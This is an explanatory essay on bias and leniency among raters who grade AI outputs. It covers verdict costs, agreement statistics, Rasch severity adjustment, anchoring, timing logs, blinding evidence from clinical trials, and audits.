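Haste and fatigue don't always lead to approval. Ibanez and Toffel describe a study in which eight judges became more likely to deny parole as they made more decisions during the day, and less likely after a food break. Critics have argued that the order of the cases wasn't random, so fatigue may not have caused the pattern. If it did, fatigue made these judges harsher even though it made inspectors more lenient.

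The amount of work each verdict requires explains the patent, restaurant and parole results better than a tendency for tired people to leave things as they are. Patent examiners and restaurant inspectors have to build a case to object, while denial is the easier decision for parole judges, according to the study of their rulings. A preference for the status quo would explain why judges kept prisoners in prison and inspectors let restaurants carry on as before, but not why patent examiners with less time granted more applications, since refusing an application preserves the status quo. However, the examiners were short of time and not necessarily tired, so the same explanation may not account for all three.

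Earlier decisions can also make people stricter, even when their effort doesn't change. In another study that Ibanez and Toffel cite, interviewers gave business-school applicants lower scores when the applicants they had seen earlier that day had scored well. The interviewers may have expected each day's scores to match the usual average. A rater who expects about one output in five to fail might similarly become suspicious after approving ten in a row, even if all ten were sound.

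If bias follows the cheaper verdict, people who design grading tasks can partly predict its direction. The cost of a verdict includes the time to record it and the expected loss if it turns out to be wrong. For a rater who hasn't checked the output, these are

cost of approving = *w·A* + *p·L*

cost of rejecting = *w·R* + (1 − *p*)*·M*

As before, *w* is the value of a minute and *p* is the chance that the output is defective. *A* and *R* are the minutes needed to record an approval and a rejection. *L* is the rater's expected loss from approving a defective output, and *M* is the expected loss from rejecting a sound one, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

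Suppose a reviewer's time is worth $0.50 a minute, 20% of outputs are defective, and approving a defective output or rejecting a good one costs $10 on average. If approving takes no extra time and rejecting takes six minutes of paperwork, approving without reading costs an average of $2 and rejecting without reading costs $11. The paperwork accounts for $3 of the $9 difference. The other $6 is because a rejection made without reading is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 20% for an approval.

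| How the client handles verdicts | Unread approval | Unread rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Only rejections need six minutes of explanation | $2 | $11 |
| Both verdicts need six minutes of explanation | $5 | $11 |
| Only approvals need six minutes of explanation | $5 | $8 |
| Rejections need a one-minute stock reason, and wrong ones carry no penalty | $2 | $0.50 |

Requiring the same explanation for both verdicts narrows the gap, but approval still takes less time. Even if only approvals needed an explanation, a rater with no other information would prefer to reject only if writing it took more than 12 minutes. But when wrong rejections carry no penalty, as in the last row, a rater who wants to finish quickly does better to reject everything unread, even though four in five outputs are sound. A worker whose appeals go unanswered may be dealing with a reviewer in that position.

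## Finding lenient raters in the ratings themselves

A client usually has thousands of ratings and very few reference labels, so it can't calculate a false-approval rate for most of its raters. It can still compare raters using data it already has, but it is hard to tell a generous rater from one who happened to receive good outputs.

### Reviewers who agree on almost everything

Companies often check how frequently two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs. Each approves 95, and they agree on 92 of the 100.

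| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| First reviewer returns | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Two reviewers who each approved 95% of outputs at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement and divides the result by the most it could have been:

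(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers returned nine different outputs in total but agreed on returning only one. The careful pair in the peer-prediction example agreed on only 82% of outputs, yet their kappa would be 0.53.

When rejections are this rare, kappa depends on a few outputs, so a low value doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If the reviewers had agreed on three returned outputs instead of one, with the same approval rates, kappa would have been 0.58.

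A high kappa doesn't prove accuracy either. Two reviewers who return the same five outputs and approve the rest have a kappa of 1, but if 20 of the outputs are defective, each has approved at least 15 defective ones. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) describes a German language test in which 18 trained raters graded essays on a four-level scale. The two most severe raters gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both graded, one of the highest agreement rates in the group. One of them shared another 21 essays with the third most lenient rater. They agreed on only five, and the lenient rater gave the higher mark on the other 16. Two equally lenient raters could have agreed as often as the two severe ones did.

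### Separating the rater from the output

A rater's average score can mislead too. Two other raters in the German test had averages of 3.45 and 3.48, on a scale coded from 2 to 5, but the rater with 3.45 had marked better essays. After adjustment for the essays each had received, that rater was the third most severe in the group, and the rater with 3.48 was more lenient than most.

The adjustment comes from the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in exam marking. It treats the chance of each score as the combined result of four things:

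log-odds of a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | Quality of the output |
| *δ* | Difficulty of the criterion (a high score for accuracy may be harder to earn than one for coherence) |
| *ρ* | Severity of the rater (negative for a lenient one) |
| *τ* | Threshold, or how hard it is to move up from *k* − 1 to *k* |

All four use the same unit, the logit. Log-odds of zero mean that the two scores are equally likely.

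In the simplest case, a rater either passes or fails an output, and every term except severity is zero. For a rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds of a pass are −0.5. The odds are e^−0.5, or about 0.61 passes for every fail, so the rater passes the output 38% of the time. A rater with a severity of −0.5 passes the same output 62% of the time.

The gap is widest for borderline outputs like this one. If the output were three logits better, the two raters would pass it 92% and 97% of the time. If it were three logits worse, they would pass it 3% and 8% of the time. The lenient rater would then make more than twice as many false approvals, but a client might need hundreds of these clearly defective outputs to notice the difference.

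Software estimates all these values together by finding the set that best explains the recorded scores. In the German test, the most severe and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart. Despite extensive training, the most severe rater would have given a typical essay about 3.0 and the most lenient about 4.2. That spread may be unusually wide. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in big pools of professional exam markers. They warn that pools of human annotators in AI work are often smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual raters can affect the results more.

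### OpenAI's summaries re-ranked

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to the scores OpenAI collected with its summary rubric. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources. Seventeen sources were versions of AI models, and the other two were human-written summaries and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

Most raters seldom used the lower scores and often gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the four criteria. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50. The researchers attribute the low kappas to scores bunching at the top. They note that the scores may have bunched because the summaries were good or because the raters couldn't tell the levels apart.

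Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. The researchers could detect that habit because their version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, which show how readily that person uses each score.

On raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment for raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. According to the analysis, the raw average of one of these models had understated its quality because severe raters had scored it.

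Some of this change had nothing to do with raters, because a simpler statistical model with no rater terms had already moved the third-placed model up to second. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source and could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor. If each fit sets its raters' average severity to zero, as is usual, comparing the fits assumes that the raters were equally generous to every source.

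Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally lenient towards all of them should have had little effect on the ranking. The new order therefore probably depends on raters who were harsher towards some sources than others, and their harsher scores may have been justified. Many of the estimates for individual raters also rest on small samples, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a "proof-of-concept".

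The adjustment removes steady differences in severity, but it doesn't make up for a lack of expertise among raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a similar model to ratings of 1,600 AI summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The adjusted quality estimates correlated at 0.41 with estimates from seven AI judges. When the researchers used only the experts' ratings, the correlation rose to 0.69.

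### Raters who never score the same outputs

Suppose one vendor's raters score only model A and give it an average of 6, while another vendor's raters score only model B and give it an average of 5. Model A may be better, or the first vendor's raters may be more lenient. More ratings of the same kind won't show which. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) explains that an analyst could raise every value in one group by the same amount without changing how well the statistical model fits the data.

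The remedy is to have some raters from each group score outputs from the other. In Linacre's example, one panel has rated boys and another has rated girls, so he suggests switching some judges between panels before data collection ends. The same step could have helped Wang and colleagues explain why one vendor's raters gave strong preferences more often than another's.

Raters can be compared even if they don't all score everything. If 12 judges each marked three essays from each of 32 people, they would produce 1,152 ratings. Linacre shows that 180 are enough to connect all the judges and writers, and that even 96 can be, with some loss of precision. In the smallest design, only one judge marks each essay, and each person's three essays go to different judges to connect them. This works if all three essays reflect the same level of ability. It would be riskier for comparing raters of AI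 outputs, because the same model can produce one excellent summary and another with an invented fact.

In the German test, one additional rater connected the other 17 by re-marking two essays from each. Random assignment can also connect raters. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* describes a writing test with 8,296 scripts, each graded by two of 16 randomly chosen raters. Sixteen raters form 120 possible pairs, so each pair would have shared about 69 scripts. For AI outputs, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest collecting three to five ratings per output, with overlap between the groups of raters. A vendor that sends each output to a single rater saves money but may leave the client unable to compare the raters.

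### A pool that is generous throughout

Overlapping ratings show which raters are more lenient than others, but not whether the whole pool is too lenient. If every rater became one logit more lenient, scores would rise just as if every output were one logit better. The model uses only the difference between quality and severity, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Analysts usually resolve this by setting the raters' average severity to zero, so any leniency they all share counts as quality.

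Without reference labels, a Rasch analysis can measure leniency only relative to the group, so the three lenient raters of OpenAI's summaries were lenient compared with their colleagues. If most of the 15 raters were giving a 7 to summaries like the one about the factory, the three "severe" raters may have been the ones applying the rubric correctly. Adjusting for their severity would then have made the results less accurate.

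The same problem affects decisions about which raters need attention. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that a company might flag the most extreme 2.5% of raters at each end for retraining. In a generous pool, that rule could send the most accurate raters for retraining. It would also flag about the same share of raters however well the pool rated.

Anchoring the scale requires outputs with independently established quality, such as planted items with known scores. The analyst holds those known scores fixed and estimates the raters' severity from the scores they give the same outputs. If experts give 50 summaries an average of 5 and the pool of raters gives them an average of 6, the pool is a point too generous on those summaries, even if its members agree perfectly.

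Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used anchoring to compare AI models with people as raters of hateful comments. When they fitted the Rasch model only to ratings from nine AI models, they could compare those models only with one another. They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings. This put the AI models on the same scale as the human raters and showed that they differed systematically from people in severity.

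*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much anchoring can help. Twelve AI judges scored student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most severe and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. The correlations alone would not have revealed this gap, because adding 100 points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Between 30 and 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that anchoring could correct. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%.

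These judges were AI models, and people may be less consistent, so a client might need more anchors to measure a person's severity equally well. The anchors' reference labels also have to be right, because if they are a point too high, a generous pool of raters will look accurate.

Sunkavalli's results also suggest caution about changed rankings. Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of AI judges by their agreement with human scores, but all of the reversals could have been due to chance. Sunkavalli ranked judges, whereas Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the models that wrote the summaries. Still, a developer should test whether a change in ranking could be due to chance before choosing a different model because of it.

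### Standards that shift during a session

A single severity value also assumes that a rater applies the same standard all day. However, Beck (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that annotators became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as a task went on. If flagging a tweet is equivalent to objecting to an output, they objected less often later in the session. They may have been tired, but they may also have learned to recognise harmless tweets.

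A rater's scores also depend on what they have just seen. In another experiment in the thesis, annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset (2025)* noticed that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. Restaurant inspectors, by contrast, recorded more violations after a bad result at the previous establishment. A rater who has just read several terrible answers might therefore score a mediocre one more leniently or more harshly.

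In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes checking his own scores for such a shift. He judged eight reports that teams wrote during a three-day event on AI incidents, scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact, execution and presentation. He read seven of them in one evening. Before submitting his scores, he ran a short script to compare those for the first four reports with those for the last four.

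| Criterion | Average for first four reports | Average for last four reports |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Execution | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Presentation | 2.50 | 3.25 |

Schipper concluded that his standard for presentation had dropped by three-quarters of a point, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that. Eight reports can be divided into a first four and a last four in 70 ways, and with these scores, 18 of those ways would show a rise at least as large. Chance would therefore produce such a rise about a quarter of the time.

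He got better evidence by rereading the first four reports. He had written a sentence explaining each score, and he checked whether those explanations still held. Two did, but he decided he had judged the other two reports too harshly. So at least part of the problem was severity at the start, not leniency at the end. But he already knew what the script had found when he reread the reports, so he may have been looking for harshness.

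Larger projects can make the comparison more reliable by giving each rater outputs in random order. Average quality should then stay level through the session, so a steady rise in scores would suggest that the rater has changed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the Rasch model to include this kind of change. It estimates how much each rater's score depends on the previous item, and whether the rater gets better or worse at distinguishing quality during the session.

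A company can also show a rater the same output twice without saying so. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree (2026)*, one annotator rated 160 pairs of texts plus eight concealed repeats. The repeated ratings matched exactly only 54% of the time, though 86% were within one point. With that much ordinary variation, a higher score on one repeated output means little. Detecting a half-point shift would take many repeats, spaced far enough apart that the rater didn't remember them.

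### What timing and approval logs can show

A severity estimate doesn't show why a rater is lenient. Rating platforms often record when a rater opened a task and when they submitted a verdict, and these times can help identify outputs the rater judged without reading.

Beck describes two habits that survey researchers already look for. Speeding means answering implausibly fast, and straightlining means choosing the same answer whatever the question. Researchers have studied both much less in annotation than in surveys. The table applies them and some related signs to approval work.

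| Sign in the log | Why it suggests haste | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes sooner than anyone could read the source | The rater didn't read it | The rater had read it for an earlier output |
| Many outputs in a row receive the same high score | The rater is straightlining | The outputs are equally good |
| Long outputs take no more time than short ones | The rater is skimming or skipping | One fact decides the verdict |
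| Approvals become faster and more frequent towards the end of a shift | The rater is tired or behind target | The rater has learned the task, or easier outputs came last |
| The rater spends time only on rejections | The rater approves anything without an obvious fault | Writing the reasons takes most of the time |

Flagging raters for working too fast could easily produce false accusations. In OpenAI's summary project, most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article. A 700-word article takes about three minutes to read, so approving a summary after 30 seconds looks suspicious, but a rater who had read the article carefully for the first summary could reasonably judge the next 18 much faster.

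Experts may also work faster because they already know the subject. Pay per task gives everyone a reason to hurry, including people who can work quickly without missing anything. Slow work is just as hard to interpret, because a rater may have left the page open or waited before submitting an AI-written critique. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. Beck describes response time as an imperfect indicator of an annotator's performance.

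Several signs together are more informative than one, especially when they show a change in the same rater's behavior. Suppose a rater who normally spends six minutes on each output and returns one in five starts approving everything in under a minute on the last day of a contract. The outputs may have been easier that day, but the client has good reason to check the work.

The client can then send random samples of the rater's fast and slow approvals to someone who doesn't know which are which. If that person finds defects in 15 of 100 fast approvals and 4 of 100 slow ones, the rater probably missed defects by hurrying. If the counts are 5 and 4, the client has little reason to make the rater slow down.

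## What blinding hides and what it changes

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judgement. For example, a person re-checking a rater's approvals works blind if they don't know which were fast and which were slow. In AI grading, a client can withhold at least five kinds of information, and withholding each one addresses a different bias.

| What the client hides | Who doesn't know it | Bias this can remove |
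|---|---|---|
| Which model, version or person produced the output | The rater | Favouring a source, or expecting it to be good or bad |
| Which result someone hopes for | The rater | Leaning towards the result that would please the client or employer |
| Scores that other people or a model have already given | The rater | Copying an earlier score or drifting towards it |
| Who the rater is | The people whose work the rater judges | Going easy on people to avoid complaints or retaliation |
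| Which outputs someone will audit | The rater | Checking only those outputs |

A client can easily hide a model's name from reviewers, but it is harder to hide what result people want. Even if the client withholds its launch date and target pass rate, a vendor's own reviewer will still know that the vendor wants the client to accept the batch. It is often easier to hide which outputs would help produce the desired result. An engineer who hopes that a new version will beat the old one can't favour it if the two answers appear in random order without names.

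### Hiding the source doesn't make checking quicker

Suppose a rater has the factory summary on screen and doesn't know which model wrote it. Hiding the source can remove favouritism and expectations about a model, but the rater still saves ten minutes by approving the summary unread instead of opening the article.

Suppose the reviewer from the batch of 100, who approves 95% of sound outputs and 60% of defective ones, grades two models and trusts model B so much that they approve all of its defective outputs when they know it wrote them.

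| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are sound | 90% | 80% |
| Pass rate when the reviewer knows the source | 91.5% | 96% |
| Pass rate when the client hides the source | 91.5% | 88% |

Blinding restores the correct ranking of the models, which may be all the client needs to choose between them. But model B's pass rate is still eight points too high, and reviewers still miss 12 of the 20 defects in every 100 of its outputs.

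Knowing the source can also affect how much people check, because they expect fewer defects from a model with a good reputation. With the values in the earlier checking calculation, a rater needs an audit rate of 34% to make checking worthwhile when 20% of outputs are defective, and no audit rate is enough when 5% are. If the client mixes equal numbers of outputs from two such models and hides the models' names, the rater expects 12.5% of outputs to be defective and needs an audit rate of 53%. At an audit rate of 60%, the rater would then check both models instead of only the weaker one. At 40%, they would check neither, so blinding can make the treatment of the models more even while reducing the care taken.

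Hiding which outputs someone will audit has a more direct effect on skipped checks. Suppose 20 outputs in a batch of 100 are defective, and a rater catches four in five of the defects in the outputs they read. The client has 35 of the 100 audited, and the rater loses $100 for each false approval the auditor finds. A rater who doesn't know which 35 will be audited has just enough reason to check all 100, and misses about four defects. A rater who does know will read only those 35 and let about 14 defects through. The client wouldn't notice the difference, because the rater reads the audited outputs equally well in both cases.

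### How a model's reputation affects its ratings

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people are wrong about which model they are using. They recruited 162 people in the US, each of whom used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Beforehand, a web page introduced the model by name and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a more capable model from the same family, and the rest saw one for a less capable model. Some people using GPT-3.5, for example, thought they had GPT-5.

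The table shows participants' average ratings after reading the page but before using the model. The last column is the gap, in standard deviations, between people whose page oversold the model and those whose page undersold it.

| Rating | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

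Participants then used the model to try to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group thought less of the model than before and the undersold group thought more of it, but the gap between them had not fully closed. The page had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by an AI judge, though more capable models did produce better work. Participants' performance on the tasks also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor.

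These effect sizes describe what people expected, so a client can't use them to estimate how many points a famous name would add to a score. Participants also gave an overall impression of a model, whereas a rater usually judges one output against a rubric. A rule that caps accuracy at 5 for any addition leaves less room for a general impression than a question about how intelligent a model seems. Framing changed people's behaviour most on the acronym task, which was the most open-ended. But everyone did that task last, so the effect may instead have grown over time.

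A good reputation can also lower a model's scores. Someone who expects a lot from the newest version may be disappointed by an average answer and mark it down. Morabito and colleagues conclude that any evaluation based on users' judgement should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected.

Their raters, who were members of their lab, scored 54 submissions for each task without knowing which model had helped to produce a submission, what its user had read about the model or how the AI judge had scored it. The raters knew the project's general aims but not which submissions would support a hoped-for result, so they couldn't favour that result. Blinding did not make them agree, since people who know nothing about a submission's source can still disagree about what is funny. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.39 for images, 0.28 for messages and 0.23 for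 acronyms.

### When people learn that an AI wrote something

Telling people that an AI was involved can lower the scores they give, in which case hiding it would raise them. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this. In a 2025 experiment by Cheong and colleagues, a line saying that AI tools had helped create a news article slightly lowered readers' ratings. Two earlier studies suggest that readers object more when they think the AI did most of the work than when they think it only edited the text.

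Hiding the source of a text can also lower its scores. In a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, machine-learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one by a language model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. Leysen and colleagues found no experiment that had tested whether a statement about AI use, on its own, changes how human reviewers rate a scientific paper.

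They ran that experiment with AI reviewers instead. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI models reviewed the different versions. No model gave a significantly different rating when the statement mentioned help with writing, code or research. All six lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10, when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave lower ratings to papers whose authors said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. People may react differently, but the result matters for projects in which an AI judge scores outputs before a human reviewer sees them. If the source could sway the judge, the client has to hide it from both the judge and the reviewer.

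Raters who grade AI outputs usually know that an AI wrote all of them, so any penalty for AI authorship applies to every model. When a project also includes human work, as OpenAI's did with human-written summaries, the penalty can fall on the AI outputs alone. If raters recognised the human summaries and marked the AI ones down, hiding the source would raise the models' scores. A client that blinds raters to correct generous grading may therefore see some scores rise.

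### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medical trials

Medicine has better measurements of blinding, because in some clinical trials two people assessed the same patients, and only one of them knew who had received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The table shows how many treatment failures the assessors recorded.

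| Patients | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison group | 686 | 563 | −18% |
| Total | 1,335 | 984 | −26% |

Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups and were especially lenient toward the new treatment. On average, they exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%, with a plausible range of 4% to 57%.

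In a typical trial, reversing the unblinded assessor's verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the exaggeration. The same could happen when comparing two model versions. Suppose blinded raters find defects in 40 of 100 outputs from the old version and 30 of 100 from the new one. If unblinded raters excuse the defects in six of the new version's outputs, its lead grows from 10 points to 16. Yet the two groups of raters would still agree on 97% of the 200 outputs, so an agreement check would raise no concern.

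A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covers trials that scored patients on a scale. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 0.23, or about two-thirds. On a seven-point rubric with a standard deviation of 1.2, the same bias would add nearly 0.3 points.

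Some of that gap may have come from differences in how the assessors examined patients rather than from blinding. The largest difference, 1.1 standard deviations, came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. The unblinded assessor was the doctor who had given the treatment and examined the patients in person, while the blinded assessors judged photographs. In the six trials where both assessors used the same kind of procedure, the average gap was only 0.09 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 0.30 in the other ten.

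Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, reached a different result by comparing separate trials. Their project, MetaBLIND, used published analyses that each combined trials on the same medical question, some with blinded assessors and some without. For outcomes that required judgement, it covered 397 trials in 46 analyses. They divided the odds ratio from unblinded trials by the one from blinded trials, so a result below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. The average was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, a later study, made a similar comparison across 858 trials and found an average of 1.00.

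Both sets of results can be right. Trials without blinding may also accept a wider range of patients and control the treatment less closely than blinded trials do, which would tend to make the treatment look less effective and hide some of the assessors' generosity. In some supposedly blinded trials, the assessors may have worked out who had received what, which would also make the two groups of trials look more alike.

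Averages can also hide biases in opposite directions. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that an assessor who worries about favouring the new treatment may overcompensate and judge it too harshly. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, another large comparison of trials, concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable.

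The estimates are also imprecise enough to overlap. The 2012 review gives a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.96 on the same measure MetaBLIND used, so an exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. And trials with two assessors are rare, so they may not represent medical trials in general.

Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patient tests whether knowing the treatment can sway an assessor better than comparing separate trials does. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, which reviews both kinds of evidence, places moderate confidence in the same-patient comparisons and low confidence in the comparisons between trials. The MetaBLIND result is still a good reason not to expect a large effect everywhere, although Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding where they can.

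An employee judging their own company's new model is in a similar position to a doctor who hopes a treatment works. A contractor with no stake in either model has less reason to favour one, so blinding may change their scores less. Blinded assessors can also overlook failures, so none of these comparisons can show how many failures both the blinded and unblinded assessors missed.

### Scoring before seeing the AI's verdict

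The experiments on people checking AI work gave good reasons to hide an AI judge's score until the rater has entered their own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, by Dietz, cites another experiment, in which Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Dietz also warns against improving the judge with corrections that people made after seeing its scores, because the judge would then learn partly from its own mistakes.

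But Dietz also objects to leaving people to grade alone. Reducing a long answer to a single number under a complicated rubric is hard, and people overlook information or interpret the rubric differently. They also change their criteria as they see more outputs, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. The work can be so daunting that people stop engaging with it.

Blinding can increase the time a rater saves by approving without checking. If an AI's help would cut a check from ten minutes to two, hiding everything the AI has produced brings it back to ten, which makes skipping the check more tempting. The rater could no longer copy the AI's score, but could still enter a 7 without reading anything.

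Dietz proposes having experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and having a language model look for them in each output. For the factory summary, an expert might list "the factory will close before the summer". The expert would write the list before seeing any score, and only once for all 19 summaries of the article. The language model might still accept "in the spring" as a match, and a list of required facts won't catch a made-up detail on some other subject.

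*Project Kaleidoscope* shows reviewers the AI judge's suggested label but still requires them to choose one themselves. It also shows them the claims that the judge has highlighted in the answer, which makes checking quicker. In a three-week pilot with eight testers, people reviewed about 40 outputs this way. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said the system made evaluation more efficient. The pilot had no comparison group that worked without the suggestions, so it can't show whether having to choose a label makes reviewers less likely to copy the judge's.

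Showing people the suggested label can also inflate a judge's measured agreement with them, as it did for GPT-4 in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. The system uses any judge with an F1 score above 0.5. If the scores are comparable, GPT-4 would have passed that threshold only against people who had seen its suggestions.

A system could instead show the highlighted passages and hide the label. Reviewers would get most of the time saving and have no verdict to copy, though they might miss a defect that the AI had failed to highlight. Another option is the order used in *EduPanel*, where experts entered their own scores, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. This takes longer than either method alone, but it gives the client a first score that independently tests the AI judge and a final score that can account for mistakes the AI pointed out.

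### Hiding the reviewer's name

Evidence from job appraisals and online labour markets suggests that reviewers will be franker when the people whose work they judge don't know who they are. But if nobody can trace a verdict to its reviewer, the penalty for a false approval in the checking calculation falls to zero, and no audit rate makes checking worthwhile. The client can avoid this by giving each reviewer a code number, so that the worker doesn't know who rejected the task but an auditor can still see that reviewer 14, say, approves defects.

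Anonymity can also make careless rejections easier, particularly if workers have no way to appeal. An appeal can go to a third person who sees the reviewer's code number and reasons but not their name. On a small team, this may not hide the reviewer's identity for long, because colleagues can recognise each other's phrasing.

### When raters can tell which model wrote an answer

A blind fails if the rater can work out what the client has hidden. In one kind of medical trial, an X-ray may show the ceramic material used in the new treatment. An AI answer can reveal which model wrote it by naming the model, or through recurring phrases, headings and ways of refusing a request. A rater who has graded hundreds of answers from one model may recognise the next within a sentence. Other clues come from the project, such as a file name or a batch that arrives the day after a new version's release.

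Projects often report using blinding without showing that it worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinded assessors, but five didn't explain how the assessors were kept blind.

The simplest test of blinding is to ask raters to guess the source of each output after they have finished scoring, since asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. Suppose raters see outputs from two models in equal numbers and guess 65 of 100 correctly. Chance would give about 50, and rarely more than 60. You would expect 65 if the raters recognised 30 outputs and guessed the other 70, getting half of those right.

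Raters can also guess correctly which model produced an output because they notice a real difference in quality. Suppose 80% of the new model's outputs are sound, compared with 60% of the old model's. A rater who knows nothing about either model's style could guess "new" for every sound output and "old" for every defective one. Those guesses would be correct for 80% of the new outputs and 40% of the old ones, or 60% overall. Asking raters to explain each guess, or testing them on pairs of outputs that experts consider equally good, would help to show whether they are recognizing style or quality.

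A more direct test is to give the same outputs false names, as Morabito and colleagues did with models. Half of the raters see an output labelled as the new version and half see it labelled as the old one, so any consistent difference in scores must come from the label. With 400 independent ratings under each name and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, chance would produce a gap of more than 0.17 points only about one time in 20. The test would probably detect a bias as large as the average in the 2013 medical review, about 0.28 points on this scale. A client can use the result to decide whether blinding is worth the trouble, but would have to deceive its raters briefly and tell them afterwards.

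If raters do recognise the models, the client can remove names and give all answers the same formatting. That works less well when the rubric covers presentation, because raters are then supposed to judge the formatting too. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would hide more, but could introduce or remove defects. It could easily change "before the summer" to "in the spring".

### Blinding in an expert-graded benchmark

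Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) used several of these measures in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, which tested language models on life cycle assessment (LCA), a method for estimating a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Eleven models answered questions from 22 tasks, and 17 practitioners with at least five years' experience submitted 168 reviews. The practitioners saw the question and the full answer, but not which model had written it. They knew that all the answers came from AI, so any general distrust of AI would have applied to all eleven models.

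The first question on the form was whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, and the experts said yes for 37% of the responses. They then rated accuracy and explanation on a four-point scale, which Donaldson and colleagues chose so that nobody could choose a middle option. When an answer was supposed to include sources, the experts had to draw a box around each citation and mark whether it was real and relevant. Approving an answer therefore took nearly as much work as criticising it. This reduces the incentive to approve answers to save time, which hiding the model's name can't do.

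The experts worked under code numbers, so the researchers could look for people who consistently gave high or low scores without knowing who they were. They found no such pattern. But 168 reviews among 17 people is about ten each, enough to detect only large differences in leniency. The researchers also compared the experts only with one another, so they couldn't have detected whether all 17 were too generous.

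## Audits, planted errors and rotation

Audits can give raters a reason to open the article behind a summary, if someone re-checks enough approvals and raters face consequences for false ones. Hiding the model's name doesn't give them that reason. The closest field trial of such audits was in pollution control in India, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the people certifying factories' emissions.

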